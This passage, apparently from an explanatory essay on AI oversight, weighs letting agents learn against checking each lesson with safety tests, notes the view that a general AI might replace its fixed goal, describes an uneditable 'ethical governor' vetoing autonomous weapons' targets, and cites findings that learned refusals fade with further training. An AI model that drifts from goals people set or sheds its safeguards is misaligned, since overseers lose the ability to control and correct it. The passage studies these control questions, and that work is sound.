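They do conflict over who should check a lesson before it takes effect. Liu and colleagues are right that an agent that can't learn will fail when its surroundings change. But people had set the agents' goals in all the drift experiments, so a ban on machines that choose their own objectives would not have prevented any of the failures. The case for oversight is strong at the adaptive level too. One compromise would let an agent start learning at any time, but apply each lesson only after the updated agent has passed the same safety tests as a frozen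 copy. The hotel robot could learn a face in the afternoon and recognize it the next morning, but an agent that has to adapt within seconds couldn't wait that long.

If Totschnig is right, a general AI might replace a fixed goal as it learned, so developers could comply with a ban on full autonomy only by not building such an AI. Dennis is less pessimistic and considers values that people impose from outside. One existing design is an "ethical governor", a program that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target under written rules based on the laws of war. Shao and colleagues found that refusals a model has learned can fade with further learning. A separate program that the agent can't edit wouldn't fade this way, but it can veto only the harms that its rules describe.
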